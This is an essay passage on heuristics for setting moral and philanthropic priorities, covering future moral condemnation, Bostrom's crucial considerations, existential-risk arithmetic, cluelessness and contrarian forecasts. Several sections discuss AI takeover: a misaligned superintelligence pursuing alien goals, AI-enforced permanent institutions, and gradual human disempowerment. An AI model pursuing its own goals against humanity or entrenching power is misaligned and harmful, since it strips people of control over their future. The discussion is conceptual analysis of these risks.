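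People tend to expect public opinion to move toward their own views. Rogers, Moore and Norton (2017), in *The Belief in a Favorable Future*, asked 254 Americans for their views on nine topics and for their predictions of how opinion would change. Among people who wanted abortion to be easier to get, 91 percent expected support for easier access to grow over the next 20 years, compared with 47 percent of those who wanted it to be harder to get. In a further study with 602 people and small cash rewards, supporters of Donald Trump thought that 49 percent of the other participants supported Trump and that 57 percent would a year later, while opponents put the figures at 37 and 29 percent. The effect was strongest for views that people considered objective, and many people see their moral convictions that way. The experiments covered periods of one to 20 years, so they don't show how people imagine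 a distant century, but people have even less evidence about a distant century with which to correct wishful thinking.

The signs, then, mainly identify practices with poor public defenses. This is useful, since a practice supported only by habit deserves a second look. But many harmless practices also have poor defenses, because nobody has ever demanded better ones. Few gardeners, for example, could give a moral justification of gardening. A weak defense is suspicious only when the accusation against the practice is serious, and people using the signs will judge which accusations are serious largely by their own values.

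### A filter more than a source of ideas

Read strictly, the sign of known arguments requires that the public has heard the case against a practice. This excludes anything that only a few specialists worry about, so it works against finding neglected problems. All four of Appiah's candidates already had reform movements in 2010. A looser reading requires only that someone has made the case, but this excludes nothing, because whoever proposes a candidate has just made that case. A writer on The Economist's blog, quoted in Big Think's *The March of Moral Progress*, suspects that most people would be quite surprised by what their grandchildren will condemn. If so, the strict reading would exclude most of the right answers.

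Appiah's opening question is better at producing new ideas when asked without the signs. One reader of Caplan's post recommends listing only practices that one does not currently consider wrong, because it is easy and comforting to imagine the future vindicating one's present beliefs. This is a good correction for the bias that Rogers and colleagues found. Another reader reports that the exercise was part of the reason they became vegan, and that it made them think hard about abortion, though they did not change sides. That is one person's account, but it shows that the question can change someone's view. The corrected exercise has the opposite weakness to the signs, because it produces a long list and gives no way to shorten it.

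Appiah may not have been looking for unknown wrongs. In the Big Think interview *We Should Be Ashamed of Our Prisons*, he treats the question as a way to recognize a moral revolution near its start, so that reformers can begin to enlist people's sense of honor and shame. The question can serve that purpose even if a practice already has critics. The signs would then help reformers judge when a campaign might succeed, not find a cause.

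### Would later generations be right?

Caplan says that even if people were certain their descendants would condemn them, this would be far from a conclusive argument, because the descendants might be wrong. He thinks imagining a hostile future is still useful because it removes the comfort of agreeing with everybody else, so people have to consider the arguments on their merits.

Holden Karnofsky took up Appiah's question in *Future-Proof Ethics* (2022), which looks for moral principles that will still seem good after a great deal of moral progress. Many readers objected that later people will simply have different views, which we have no reason to care about. Karnofsky answered in *"Moral progress" vs. the simple passage of time* that progress means only changes the reader would regard as improvements, for instance because they come from better knowledge and reasoning. This definition deals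 with the objection, but it also means that no future survey of opinion could show that a prediction was mistaken. The forecast becomes a way of asking what one would believe after more thought.

Whether past changes in moral opinion offer any guidance depends on why they happened. The philosopher Michael Huemer argues that moral opinion has moved in one direction over a very long period and on many issues, including war, slavery, torture and votes for women. He thinks the best explanation is that there are objective moral truths and people have slowly been discovering them. If he is right, extending the trend should bring us closer to the truth.

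The main rival explanation is wealth. Robin Hanson points out in *Testing Moral Progress* that national values vary along a few broad dimensions, one of which closely follows average income, both across countries and within them over time. An unusual jump in wealth brings an unusual jump in values. On this account, a forecaster could correctly predict what a rich society will condemn without learning anything about what is wrong. Hopster (2019) argues against Huemer in *Explaining historical moral convergence* that the historical record makes more sense if there are no moral truths independent of human minds.

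Hanson also argues from the theory of rational belief that a steady moral trend is a poor fit for efficient learning. People who learn efficiently do not change their minds in a foreseeable direction, because anyone who can see where the evidence is leading should already have moved there. The trend could still fit slow learning by people who have reasons not to learn, which is what Appiah's sign of avoided facts describes. Someone who notices what everyone else is avoiding might then get ahead of the trend. This is probably the best case for the method, but it assumes that there is something to learn.

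There may also be no trend to extend. Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Does the Arc of History Bend Toward Justice?*, imagines a society's values as 26 settings, each between −1 and +1. If values drift at random, a setting is as likely to move one way as the other, and the best guess about future opinion is present opinion. If societies move toward the truth and the right setting is +0.8, a society that starts at −0.6 should rise, with some reversals, and one already near +0.8 should stay there. Historians could in principle check which pattern holds across many cultures and centuries, but Schwitzgebel only outlines this test and says it would be difficult to do well.

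*Convergence and Compromise* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, Forethought, 2025) gives several reasons why even genuine past progress may not continue. Liberal values may have spread because of who won particular wars, or because they suit industrial economies. By the standards of people who care about animals, some things have become worse. Factory farming did not exist in 1900 and killed more than 70 billion land animals a year by 2025. Most relevant here, much past reform happened because the victims organized, protested and went on strike. Chickens cannot do that, and a company could design digital minds never to complain. Later generations might then never condemn a wrong done to such beings, however serious it was. Someone who relies on predictions of future opinion will tend to overlook the victims least able to change it.

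### Which AI causes came from this question?

The question's clearest link is to AI welfare. Karnofsky begins with Appiah's version of it and argues that a future-proof ethics should count any being capable of pleasure and suffering, whether a farm animal or a reinforcement learner. But Tomasik had applied the same criterion to reinforcement learners eight years earlier, starting from animals rather than from what future generations would condemn. Karnofsky also says that about half the motivation for the essay was to explain views already common in effective altruism. The question gave supporters of AI welfare another argument for their cause, but there is no sign that anyone found the cause by asking it.

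The question is even less suited to finding the problem of AI alignment. Appiah's signs concern established customs with existing victims, and in 2010 powerful AI systems did not exist, so there were no customs involving them. Caplan deliberately excludes harms that follow from innocent-looking actions through a long and complex chain of events, arguing that posterity does not blame Gavrilo Princip's mother for the First World War, which his shots set off. One reader suggested that the future will condemn the present for its willingness to risk destroying all of mankind, but nobody would be left to condemn it if that destruction happened.

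## Looking for arguments that overturn a plan

Caplan left out harms that arise through long chains of events. The third heuristic on Vaughan's list is to follow such chains, because an argument several steps removed from a plan can show that the plan does harm or that something else matters far more. In *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*, a talk at an effective altruism conference in Oxford, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) illustrates the idea with a hiker who has a map and a compass. The hiker keeps fine-tuning the route and works out how much water to pour away to walk faster. Then the hiker sees that the magnet in the compass has come loose, so the needle may be pointing anywhere and all the careful fine-tuning is worthless.

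Bostrom informally defines a crucial consideration as an idea or argument that might show the need for a major change of direction or priority, not just a small adjustment. More exactly, he defines it as a consideration that radically changes the expected value (the sum of each possible outcome's value times its probability) of some high-level subgoal. The exact definition takes the final goal as fixed, for instance the greatest total well-being, and concerns whether an intermediate aim such as economic growth serves it. It doesn't cover arguments against the final goal itself, so Bostrom uses the informal definition for those.

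### Seven steps on nanotechnology

Several crucial considerations can bear on the same subgoal and point in opposite directions. Bostrom calls such a sequence a deliberation ladder. His main example is whether to support more funding for nanotechnology, by which he means atomically precise manufacturing. Some of the reasoning comes from Eric Drexler's book *Engines of Creation*. The advice changes at every step:

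1. Fund it, because it could bring better medicine, manufacturing and clean energy.
2. Do not fund it, because it could also produce new weapons of mass destruction that threaten humanity's survival.
3. Fund it, because somebody will develop it sooner or later, and the risk is greater if responsible people leave it to irresponsible ones.
4. Do not add funding, because the responsible people are already ahead. More money would only bring the technology sooner and leave less time to prepare.
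5. Fund it as heavily as possible, because nobody will prepare seriously until a huge project is under way. A project that starts early starts from a lower level of knowledge and takes longer, which leaves more time for preparation.
6. Oppose extra funding, because it would be better to get superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) or ubiquitous surveillance first. Either could contain the dangers of nanotechnology, while nanotechnology would not reduce theirs.
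7. Do not oppose it, because opposition would antagonize the scientists involved and make others see the critics as anti-science. A small group can hardly change a national budget, but it might persuade friendly researchers to add safeguards.

Invented numbers make the two arguments about timing clearer. Suppose a project would take 20 years if it started today but only eight if it started in ten years, because general science will have advanced. The early start delivers the technology two years later than the late start, but allows 20 years of serious preparation instead of eight. For the argument about order, suppose nanotechnology has a 10 percent chance of destroying humanity and superintelligence a 20 percent chance. If nanotechnology comes first, humanity has to survive both dangers, with a chance of 0.9 × 0.8, or 72 percent. If superintelligence comes first and then removes the danger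 from nanotechnology, the chance is 80 percent. This reasoning relies on Bostrom's technological completion conjecture, that people will eventually develop every important technology unless civilization collapses. If the conjecture is wrong, never building nanotechnology is also an option.

Bostrom finds the ladder disconcerting, since nothing suggests that the seventh step is the last. But the format probably exaggerates the problem, because each step treats the newest argument as decisive. Someone who weighed all the arguments together would change position less often. The reasoning also made some progress, since it began with a choice between more money and less and ended with advice to befriend researchers and work on safeguards, which the person on the first step had not considered. Nobody has been able to test that advice, because the huge project never began.

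### Why the advice keeps changing

Few people meet this many reversals when planning their own lives. Bostrom gives four reasons why someone who cares about the total well-being of everyone, including those in the distant future, should expect them.

One reason is lack of practice. Billions of people have tried to have a healthy family and a decent career and have learned from the results, and evolution may have given people desires they have some chance of satisfying. But nobody has experience steering civilization over millions of years. The goal itself is also hard to understand, for instance if the universe turns out to be infinite.

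Bostrom also thinks humanity may be fairly close to a turning point in history, such as the arrival of superintelligence. People are near enough to see some of what will shape the future, but too far away to see clearly what to do about it. The last reason is that researchers only recently found the concepts that make such discoveries possible, and have not yet exhausted them.

If new concepts are the main cause of the reversals, they should become rarer as researchers work through those concepts. If the main cause is a lack of feedback, more thinking may never produce stable advice, because nobody can observe how a plan affects the world a million years from now.

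### Signposts

Bostrom's response to the difficulty borrows from chess. A program cannot calculate every line of play to the end of the game, so it looks some moves ahead and then scores the position with a simple formula that counts things like pieces, mobility and the safety of the king. Bostrom wants a comparable formula for doing good. The search has three stages:

1. Fix the goal and find a practical stand-in for it. Bostrom uses a rule he calls Maxipok, which is to maximize the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe.
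2. Choose signposts, which are broad features of the world that might help or hinder that goal.
3. Work out whether more of each would be good or bad, before asking how anyone could affect it.

A useful signpost has to meet two requirements that pull against each other. People must be able to tell whether a given action moves the world toward it, and they must have strong reasons for thinking that more of it is good. "Expected value" fails the first requirement, because it is good by definition but gives no help in judging a particular action. The number of people in a lecture room fails the second, since it is easy to count but nobody knows whether a larger number would be better. Bostrom's tentative answers in 2014 included these:

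| Signpost | Is more of it good? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Faster computer hardware | No | Advanced AI would arrive sooner, and people could build it with less understanding |
| A long lead for the first AI project | Yes | The leader could slow down at the end to add safety measures |
| Solutions to the problem of controlling AI | Yes | Better control lowers the risk from superintelligence |
| International peace and cooperation | Yes | Countries would be less likely to use powerful technologies against each other |
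| Economic growth | Unclear | People who have thought hard about it disagree |
| Preventing small and medium-sized catastrophes | Unclear | Smaller disasters might lead to better safeguards or might cause civilization to collapse |

These answers can make ordinary helpfulness look doubtful. Bostrom imagines a secretary in Oxford's computer science department who sets up a mailing list so that staff no longer have to type in every address. The main long-run effect could be slightly faster progress in AI, which would mean the mailing list had made the world worse. This reasoning is a poor guide for a secretary, because the effect is tiny, its direction is a guess, and a department that treated efficiency as suspect would also do its safety research badly.

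The method is more useful for comparing fields. In *A conversation with Dr. Nick Bostrom* (2015), interview notes that Open Philanthropy published while exploring risks from technology, Bostrom says that adding 100 talented people to AI safety and 100 to AI development would reduce existential risk substantially, even if faster AI is bad in itself, because safety is a much smaller field. If 50 people worked on safety and 10,000 on development, the additions would triple the safety field and enlarge the other by 1 percent. Bostrom calls safety the part of AI where faster progress would most clearly help. This conclusion holds up under several of the arguments that reverse the advice on AI as a whole, though safety work can also make AI products more useful and so speed up their development.

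A long lead for one AI developer has held up less well as a signpost, because its value depends on who is ahead. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, a summary of the Oxford philosopher's views, warns that if AI begins to improve itself, the first company to reach that point could pull many years ahead. That prospect would make companies race harder and concentrate power. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper by MacAskill and Assadi, likewise suggests spreading power over the institutions that govern advanced AI so that no company or country dominates. Bostrom says a long lead gives a careful developer time for safety work, but it also gives a careless or ambitious one time to take control.

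### The size of the future

Vaughan's example of a crucial consideration, that most of the value at stake lies in the far future, has had more influence than any other. Bostrom's 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste* reaches it in two steps. The stars give off energy that could support enormous numbers of people, so every year of delay in settling space loses a great many possible lives. This seems to favor developing technology as fast as possible. But the resources will last so long that a delay loses little compared with never settling space at all. If the future could last a billion years, a one-year delay loses a billionth of it, while cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point gains a hundredth, as much as ten million years of delay would lose. Safety therefore matters far more than speed. Bostrom concluded that for someone who wants to maximize total well-being, reducing existential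 risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four".

The argument for prioritizing AI depends on an estimate of where the risk lies. Humans have survived about 3,000 centuries of asteroids and volcanic eruptions, so the natural risk of extinction in any one century is probably well under 1 percent. We have no such record of surviving new technologies. Superintelligence might arrive this century, and in 2014 very few people were working on how to control it. Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice* therefore ranked AI alignment as the highest priority.

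The heuristic gave higher priority to an existing idea, that AI might be dangerous. The mathematician I. J. Good had written about an "intelligence explosion" in 1965. In 2014 superintelligence seemed remote, and a donor who counted only people alive now had little reason to prioritize a small chance of a distant disaster. Counting all future people made even a small reduction in risk hugely valuable. This argument has become less necessary as the danger has come to seem closer. A 1 percent chance of killing eight billion people is 80 million expected deaths, which would be a priority on almost any view.

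The philosopher David Thorstad has challenged the arithmetic. Bentham's Bulldog (2025), in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, rejects the challenge and gives 10^52 as an example of how many people might live good lives in the future. With that number, lowering the risk of extinction by one part in a trillion trillion saves 10^28 lives in expectation. One of Thorstad's objections is that such figures ignore the risks that humanity would face later. Suppose each century of survival has value v and the risk of extinction is r in every century, this one included. The expected value of the future is then

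v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

At a risk of 10 percent per century, this comes to the value of nine centuries. Eliminating the risk for this century alone raises it to ten. The gain is exactly v, the value of one century, for any r, because the later risks remain.

The usual reply is that the present is especially dangerous and that the risk will fall once humanity gets through it. If it fell to one in a million per century, people who survived this century could expect about a million more centuries, and removing a 10 percent risk now would be worth about 100,000 centuries. The astronomical figures therefore depend on the later risk being very low, which nobody can measure. Superintelligence could make it that low by protecting humanity from other threats, as Bostrom suggests in the nanotechnology ladder. Without a change like that, reducing extinction risk is still valuable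 but does not automatically outrank other causes.

The conclusion also depends on giving weight to people who may never exist. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, leaves them out and considers only people alive now. He assumes that they have about 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence could cure ageing and so extend this to about 1,400. If launching it carries a risk x of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy as long as

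(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any risk below about 97 percent. Waiting makes sense in this model if safety research is lowering the risk, but the best delay is usually no more than a few years. In 2014 Bostrom's signposts had favored slower AI. The difference comes mostly from whose interests count, which is the step that the search method fixes at the start.

In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls the accelerationism he finds in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* "abhorrent". Bostrom replies in the paper's LessWrong discussion that he does not hold this view all things considered, and that it may be one part of a more complex ethics. The calculation is still useful because it shows that the case for a long delay relies heavily on future generations. But its result also depends on the 1,400-year life expectancy. If superintelligence raised life expectancy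 only from 40 years to 60, the same formula would accept risks only up to a third.

### Ensuring survival or improving the future

Another line of criticism accepts that the far future matters most but denies that survival is the main thing to work on. MacAskill's *Better Futures* (2025) separates two ways to help. Surviving means avoiding a catastrophe that leaves a future of almost no value, and flourishing means making the future better if humanity does avoid one. As an illustration, MacAskill supposes that humanity has an 80 percent chance of survival and that a future with survival will be 10 percent as good as the best humanity could achieve. The expected value is then 0.8 × 0.1, or 8 percent of the best. Making survival certain would raise this to 10 percent, a gain of 2 points. Making the future as good as possible, without changing the chance of survival, would raise it to 80 percent,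 a gain of 72 points. In this example, the problem of flourishing is 36 times as large.

The factor of 36 covers only importance, because donors cannot buy a complete solution to either problem. Solving a thirty-sixth of the flourishing problem, which means raising the value of the future from 10 to 12.5 percent of the best, would do as much good as ending the threat to survival. MacAskill thinks flourishing is also more neglected, because people already have selfish reasons to avoid a catastrophe. He admits that it is probably less tractable, so he ranks the two kinds of work roughly equal. This seems a fair reading of his numbers, but they depend on the 10 percent estimate, which someone who expects survivors to build a good world by themselves would have much less reason to accept.

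*Beyond Existential Risk* turns the same thought into an argument against Maxipok. An action can raise the probability of avoiding catastrophe, P, or the value of the future if people do avoid it, K. Compared with doing nothing, its total effect is

(change in P) × (old K) + (new P) × (change in K)

MacAskill and Assadi imagine that advanced bioweapons carry a 1 percent risk of extinction this century, and that a strong world government would remove it. The government would also be permanently more authoritarian, which would make the future 5 percent less valuable. If the old K is 1, the first part of the formula is 0.01 × 1, a gain of 0.01, and the second is 1 × (−0.05), a loss of 0.05. Under Maxipok, the government should be chosen, although it would make the future worse by 0.04 overall.

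Bostrom's defense is that futures tend to be either very good or nearly worthless, in part because a decent civilization would probably improve until it came close to the best possible. MacAskill and Assadi answer that a dictator who never dies could prefer almost anything, and that rival groups with different values might divide space between them. Either could leave the future anywhere between worthless and ideal. They also consider whether the effects of everything short of extinction will fade over time, which would make survival the only lasting thing to influence. Against this, they argue that advanced AI could enforce a constitution forever, since digital enforcers can copy themselves and check that their goals have not changed.

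A reader of the forum post *Against Maxipok* objects that most arrangements of this kind that matter over the long term would leave the future less than a tenth as good as it could have been, and so would already count as existential catastrophes. If so, much of the dispute is about how large a loss must be to count as one. The world government in the example loses only 5 percent, so Maxipok would still give no weight to preventing it. But the example assumes that someone can predict a permanent loss of 5 percent, which is much harder than recognizing extinction as a loss.

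These critics still rank AI near the top, because they expect it to be the most likely way for anyone to make institutions permanent. But within AI work, they would rank preventing an AI takeover alongside preventing a takeover by a small group of people, settling the legal status of digital minds, and delaying irreversible decisions.

### The simulation argument and infinite ethics

Other equally broad arguments have given people very little to act on. In his 2003 simulation argument, Bostrom argued that at least one of three things is true: almost all civilizations like ours die out before they can run detailed simulations of their ancestors, almost none that could run them choose to, or we are almost certainly living in such a simulation. The reasoning is that if a few advanced civilizations each ran a million simulated histories, nearly everyone who seemed to be living in the early twenty-first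 century would be simulated.

The possibility that we live in a simulation could be a crucial consideration for anyone who puts the far future first, as Tomasik (2016) explains in *How the Simulation Argument Dampens Future Fanaticism*. Suppose there is one original Earth and a million short-lived simulations of it. A person who helps a neighbor does so in all of them, since all the copies make the same decision, but only the copy on the original Earth can affect the far future. Short-term help therefore becomes about a million times as valuable relative to work on the far future. Tomasik's rough estimate still favored the far future by several powers of ten, so the argument narrows the gap but doesn't reverse the advice. The remaining worry is that whoever runs the simulation might switch it off. One precaution would be to avoid physics experiments that might reveal the simulation, but no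 one knows whether this would lower the risk or raise it.

Infinite ethics threatens the goal of maximizing total well-being. If the universe contains infinitely many happy people and infinitely many unhappy ones, saving a million lives leaves both numbers infinite. Someone with this goal then has no reason to prefer saving those lives to doing nothing, which Bostrom calls infinite paralysis. Even a small chance that the universe is infinite causes the problem, because 1 percent of infinity is still infinite. One can avoid it by adding up only the differences that an action makes. This gives the ordinary advice in ordinary cases, but it fails if an action might affect infinitely many people. Philosophers have written a lot about the puzzle, but it has had almost no effect on what donors do.

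As causes, both have been dead ends so far. Bostrom still thinks they matter, but in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* he sets them aside as "arcane". The slides for his 2014 talk listed a dozen or so areas where crucial considerations might remain, among them aliens, baby universes, insects and the subroutines inside AI systems. Insects and subroutines have since gained organized supporters, who also reached them by widening the moral circle. These two areas involve beings that people could treat better. The argument from the size of the future likewise gave people a concrete aim, lowering particular risks, which explains much of its success.

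### When nobody knows whether a plan does good or harm

The main weakness of the heuristic follows from its successes. If one argument can reverse a plan, another may reverse it again. Suppose a plan seems to have expected value V, and there is a chance q that some further consideration would show its value to be −V. The expected value becomes

(1 − q) × V + q × (−V) = (1 − 2q)V

If a consideration has probability q of reversing the sign of a plan's value V, the plan's expected value is (1 − 2q)V, or 0.2V when q = 0.4. If several independent considerations might each reverse the sign, their factors multiply, so four considerations that each have a 20 percent chance of doing so leave 0.6⁴V, or about 0.13V.

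A fifth of an astronomical number is still astronomical, so the discount alone would not persuade someone who prioritizes the far future to switch to other work. The greater problem is that q is hard to estimate reliably. An estimate of 0.4 gives 0.2V and an estimate of 0.6 gives −0.2V, and hardly anyone could justify choosing one estimate over the other. When V is very large, a small error in q can change the expected value from hugely positive to hugely negative.

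Bostrom offers several partial remedies. The most basic is to avoid hasty, irreversible actions. Another is to fund more analysis. If q is 0.4 and research could reveal whether the plan is good or bad, one could carry it out only if it is good. That is worth 0.6V, three times the value of going ahead without the research. The comparison assumes that research can find the answer and that waiting does no harm. Delaying superintelligence would do harm, at least if it could cure disease, since about 170,000 people die every day.

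Bostrom also advises changing one's estimates less than a striking new argument seems to justify, because another may follow. Chess programs do something similar when they reach a position in the middle of an exchange of pieces and keep calculating until the exchange is over before scoring it. For doubts about morality itself, he suggests imagining a parliament in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to its probability, and doing what the delegates would agree on. Someone whose altruistic reasoning keeps reversing could also give more weight to nearer and more personal goals for the time being. Finally, he recommends making civilization wiser so that later people can decide better, though the value of this depends on whether those people will use their power well, which is also uncertain.

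In *Cluelessness*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves explains why such doubts may not cancel out by contrasting them with a case in which doubts do. Helping an old woman across the road delays other people by a few seconds, which changes which children they conceive and, through those children, later history. These effects will almost certainly be larger than the benefit to the woman. But there is exactly as much reason to think that helping her will lead to a future dictator as to think that not helping will. These possibilities cancel in expectation, so the decision can rest on the foreseeable effects.

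Greaves thinks other cases are harder. Insecticide-treated bednets save children from malaria, and charity evaluators count the years of life saved. Saving the children also affects population size, and there are serious arguments both that a larger population is good and that it is bad. Outside funding for health care might also weaken the pressure on governments to provide it. These effects could be larger than the direct benefit. The arguments are of different kinds, and there is no reason to expect them to be equally strong, so one cannot assume that they cancel out. Greaves calls this situation complex cluelessness.

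One way to describe the situation is to replace single probabilities with the range of probabilities that the evidence allows, from those on which bednets are beneficial to those on which they are harmful. On the account that Greaves finds most promising, it is then indeterminate whether giving the money is permissible. The donor still has to choose, but can't treat the options as equally good, as they could with two identical loaves.

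This is a problem for the argument that favors AI over bednets because the far future is so large. The far-future effects of AI work are at least as hard to trace as those of bednets, and an argument that makes those effects decisive also makes the uncertainty about them decisive. MacAskill reports in a footnote to *Better Futures* that many people who work on preventing astronomical amounts of suffering have concluded that they are clueless about how to do it.

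Greaves is unsure how much should follow from her argument. People choosing a career or deciding whether to have children also face strong reasons on both sides and no agreed way to weigh them, and most use their judgment. She suggests that altruists who feel paralyzed may be overreacting, or that their discomfort has another source. But Bostrom's account of the reversals points to a difference, because someone who chooses the wrong career usually finds out within a few years and can change it, while a donor in 2026 will never learn whether a grant improved the distant future.

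## Reversing common assumptions, and how contrarian bets turned out

A search for crucial considerations usually begins with an argument and follows it until it overturns something. One can also begin with what people in a field already believe and suppose that they are wrong. The procedure has four steps:

1. List what people in the field take for granted, including things nobody bothers to write down.
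2. Negate each item.
3. Ask what would be urgent if the negation were true.
4. Ask why informed people still hold the original assumption.

Aid agencies, for example, long assumed that poor families would waste gifts of money, so they handed out food, tools and training. If that assumption is false, someone should find a cheap way to send families cash. Skeptical donors mostly feared that families would spend the money on alcohol and tobacco, but trials in many countries have since found little sign of this. GiveDirectly, a charity that sends cash without conditions, has given away hundreds of millions of dollars.

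People easily confuse denying a claim with asserting its opposite. The negation of "a more intelligent machine would be more benevolent" is that such a machine might not be, which is much easier to believe than that it would be malevolent. Most negations of common assumptions are false, because people in any field are right about most of what they take for granted. The main way to filter them is to ask why others disagree, and a searcher who never asks ends up with a long list of crank ideas. A candidate looks better if other people have never considered the matter or have a motive for avoiding it. If they have considered it and have a reply, the searcher has to understand the reply before going further.

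### Would a smarter machine be kinder?

Eliezer Yudkowsky did more than almost anyone to spread the idea that AI could destroy humanity, but he first believed that a superintelligence would inevitably be good. He describes the change in a series of autobiographical essays from 2008. In *My Childhood Death Spiral* he recalls learning about the idea of an intelligence explosion in 1996 and deciding at once to spend his life bringing one about. When someone asked how he knew that a superintelligence would be moral, he thought the questioner was refusing to see how much intelligence matters. He reasoned that his own ethics depended on his intelligence, and that nobody can explain the prisoner's dilemma, a standard puzzle about cooperation, to a chimpanzee, so a superintelligence would surely have superior morality.

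By 1997 he had a more formal argument, which he reconstructs in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*. Let q be the chance that life has a meaning, and suppose that if it has none, every outcome is worth zero. If life does have a meaning, let a future with superintelligence be worth V and a future without it W. The expected value of building one is then

q × V + (1 − q) × 0 = qV

and the expected value of not building one is qW. The chance that life is meaningless drops out of the comparison, so one can act as though it has a meaning. Humans have argued for thousands of years about what that meaning is, so they need a superintelligence to work it out, which makes V larger than W. Anyone who predicted that the machine would kill everybody was either claiming that this would be the right thing to do or claiming that nothing is right, and in the second case they had no grounds to object.

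The weak point is the claim that V is larger than W, which holds only if the machine acts on whatever it discovers. Yudkowsky assumed that "should" would bind any mind that understood it, and he "did not even think to explicitly note" this assumption. The procedure starts with a list of assumptions because people can't negate one they haven't noticed.

He took about six years to give it up. According to *My Naturalistic Awakening*, in 2001 he was recommending that developers make AI friendly just to be safe, while doubting that a superintelligence could turn everything within its reach into paperclips. He dates the break to his work on a science fiction story involving a physical device that made some outcomes happen without thinking. Comparing the device with human intelligence and natural selection, he saw that all three push the future into a narrow range of outcomes, and he called any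 such thing an optimization process. The goals of such a process are separate from its power to achieve them, so a powerful machine with different goals would pursue those just as effectively. When he looked at his 1997 design again, he concluded that it would have wiped out humanity and filled the reachable universe with generic tools, such as computers with no programs to run.

Without that assumption, it becomes urgent to work out how to give a machine good goals before anyone builds a very powerful one. This is the problem of AI alignment. Yudkowsky's institute originally aimed to build a superintelligence, but it turned to working on alignment.

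This story only partly supports the procedure. Someone suggested the opposite view to Yudkowsky early on, but he dismissed it because he didn't yet have the concept he needed to make sense of it. He also admits that he used to ask whether he was allowed to hold beliefs he liked, and whether he was forced to hold beliefs he disliked. Someone with this habit can easily explain why everyone else disagrees, whoever is right.

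The original assumption still has serious defenders. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, argues that good goals are probably too complex for programmers to write down, so a machine would have to reason about what its own goals are. A superintelligence would see especially clearly that there is no sharp line between one agent's goals and another's, so it might come to take everyone's goals into account. But this argument doesn't apply to a machine with simple, fixed goals, and Petersen claims only that things may turn out better than Bostrom fears. Alignment is urgent as long as benevolence isn't guaranteed, so the argument doesn't refute the reversed assumption.

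Karnofsky's experience shows how hard the last step can be for an outsider. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), a critique of Yudkowsky's organization, he writes that the argument for AI being unfriendly by default had always seemed to him to skip important steps. For a long time, though, he thought he might have misunderstood it. Both explanations were reasonable. He later came to take the risk seriously, and Open Philanthropy, which he led, became one of the largest funders of work on it.

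### Would aligned AI systems be enough?

Alignment researchers commonly assumed that if every AI system reliably does what its users or developers intend, the future will go well for people. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues reject this in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They start by observing that economies, governments and cultures have served human interests partly because they cannot run without people. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. A government that depends on its citizens' work has a reason to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content, even if they have no vote.

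AI could gradually remove this dependence. Suppose one company replaces its managers with AI systems and grows faster than its rivals, who then have to do the same. Every system does exactly what its owner wants. But as human work earns a smaller share of income, governments collect less tax from wages and come to rely on whoever owns the machines. The owners can then pay for lobbying and media that make further changes easier. Kulveit and colleagues argue that effects in the economy, politics and culture could reinforce one another until people permanently lose any real influence, even if no AI system rebels. If they are right, it is urgent to measure how much influence people still have and to design institutions that preserve it, and aligning individual systems would not accomplish either task.

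One objection is that AI systems that really served their users would warn them about this and help them organize against it. That would help, but companies would still compete, and one that keeps humans in charge may lose business to one that doesn't, even if both know where this is leading. So the outcome depends heavily on whether people coordinate while they still have leverage. Oil-funded states give some support to both sides. Rulers who don't need to tax their citizens often feel little need to answer to them, but Norway, which was already a stable democracy when it found oil, has remained one.

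Nobody can yet say who was right about either reversal, because the events in question have not happened yet. But the people who worried early about AI have also made other contrarian bets, staking time, money or reputation on a view that most informed people rejected. Some of those bets have been settled, and they offer some evidence of how reliable these people's judgment is when they disagree with the majority.

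### COVID-19

LessWrong is the main forum of the rationalists, a community that formed around Yudkowsky's essays on clear thinking and overlaps heavily with effective altruism. Its members often say that they saw the pandemic coming before almost everyone else, and some offer this as a reason to trust them about AI. Yarrow Bouchard, a critic of the community, checked the dates in December 2025 and called the claim a myth. These are some of the main ones:

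| Date in 2020 | Public, press and authorities | Rationalists and effective altruists |
|---|---|---|
| Late January | In a Morning Consult poll, 37 percent of Americans are very concerned about the virus spreading in the US | An EA Forum post puts the chance of more than 50 million deaths within a year above 2 percent |
| February 2 | The New York Times reports that many leading experts now think a pandemic likely | LessWrong has one cautious thread on stocking up |
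| February 25 | The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) warns that disruption to daily life may be severe | On LessWrong, the top answer to a question about canceling a workshop cites CDC guidance |
| February 27–28 | Canada's health minister has already advised people to stockpile food and medicine | *Seeing the Smoke*, a blog post that also ran on LessWrong, urges readers to prepare |

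Bouchard concludes that LessWrong became alarmed at about the same time as everyone else, and on some comparisons a few days later. A LessWrong member had reached a similar conclusion in 2020 in *Has LessWrong been a good early alarm bell for the pandemic?*, which counts six relevant posts up to February 20 and a flood of them after February 27. This suggests that the forum lagged the stock market by about a week. One commenter points out that the number of posts is a poor measure, because even if somebody had published a perfect survival guide on February 11, the flood would still have come once everyone else noticed the danger. Others reply that shares only began to fall sharply on February 24, and that rationalists did much of their preparing in private.

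The polls are also weaker evidence than they look. People can tell a pollster they are very concerned without doing anything about it, and Bouchard herself notes that they gave surprisingly high answers about Ebola and Zika too. The community's defenders say that its members were unusually willing to act on a small chance of disaster. Wei Dai, a LessWrong contributor, reportedly made about 700 percent by betting on a fall in the market. But people are more likely to mention trades that worked, and another member, who sold just after Dai's comment and bought back the following Monday, gained only about 3 percent. The EA Forum post is better evidence. A 2 percent chance of 50 million deaths means a million expected deaths, which was a good reason to prepare in January even though the most likely outcome was far less serious.

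A reader who works in an Australian emergency department reported that LessWrong had consistently predicted the hospital management's decisions two or three days ahead. Dominic Cummings, then the British prime minister's chief adviser, has credited rationalist writing with changing his mind about the government's policy. His account is evidence of the writers' influence, but it doesn't show that they were first, since experts were already giving public warnings when he read their work.

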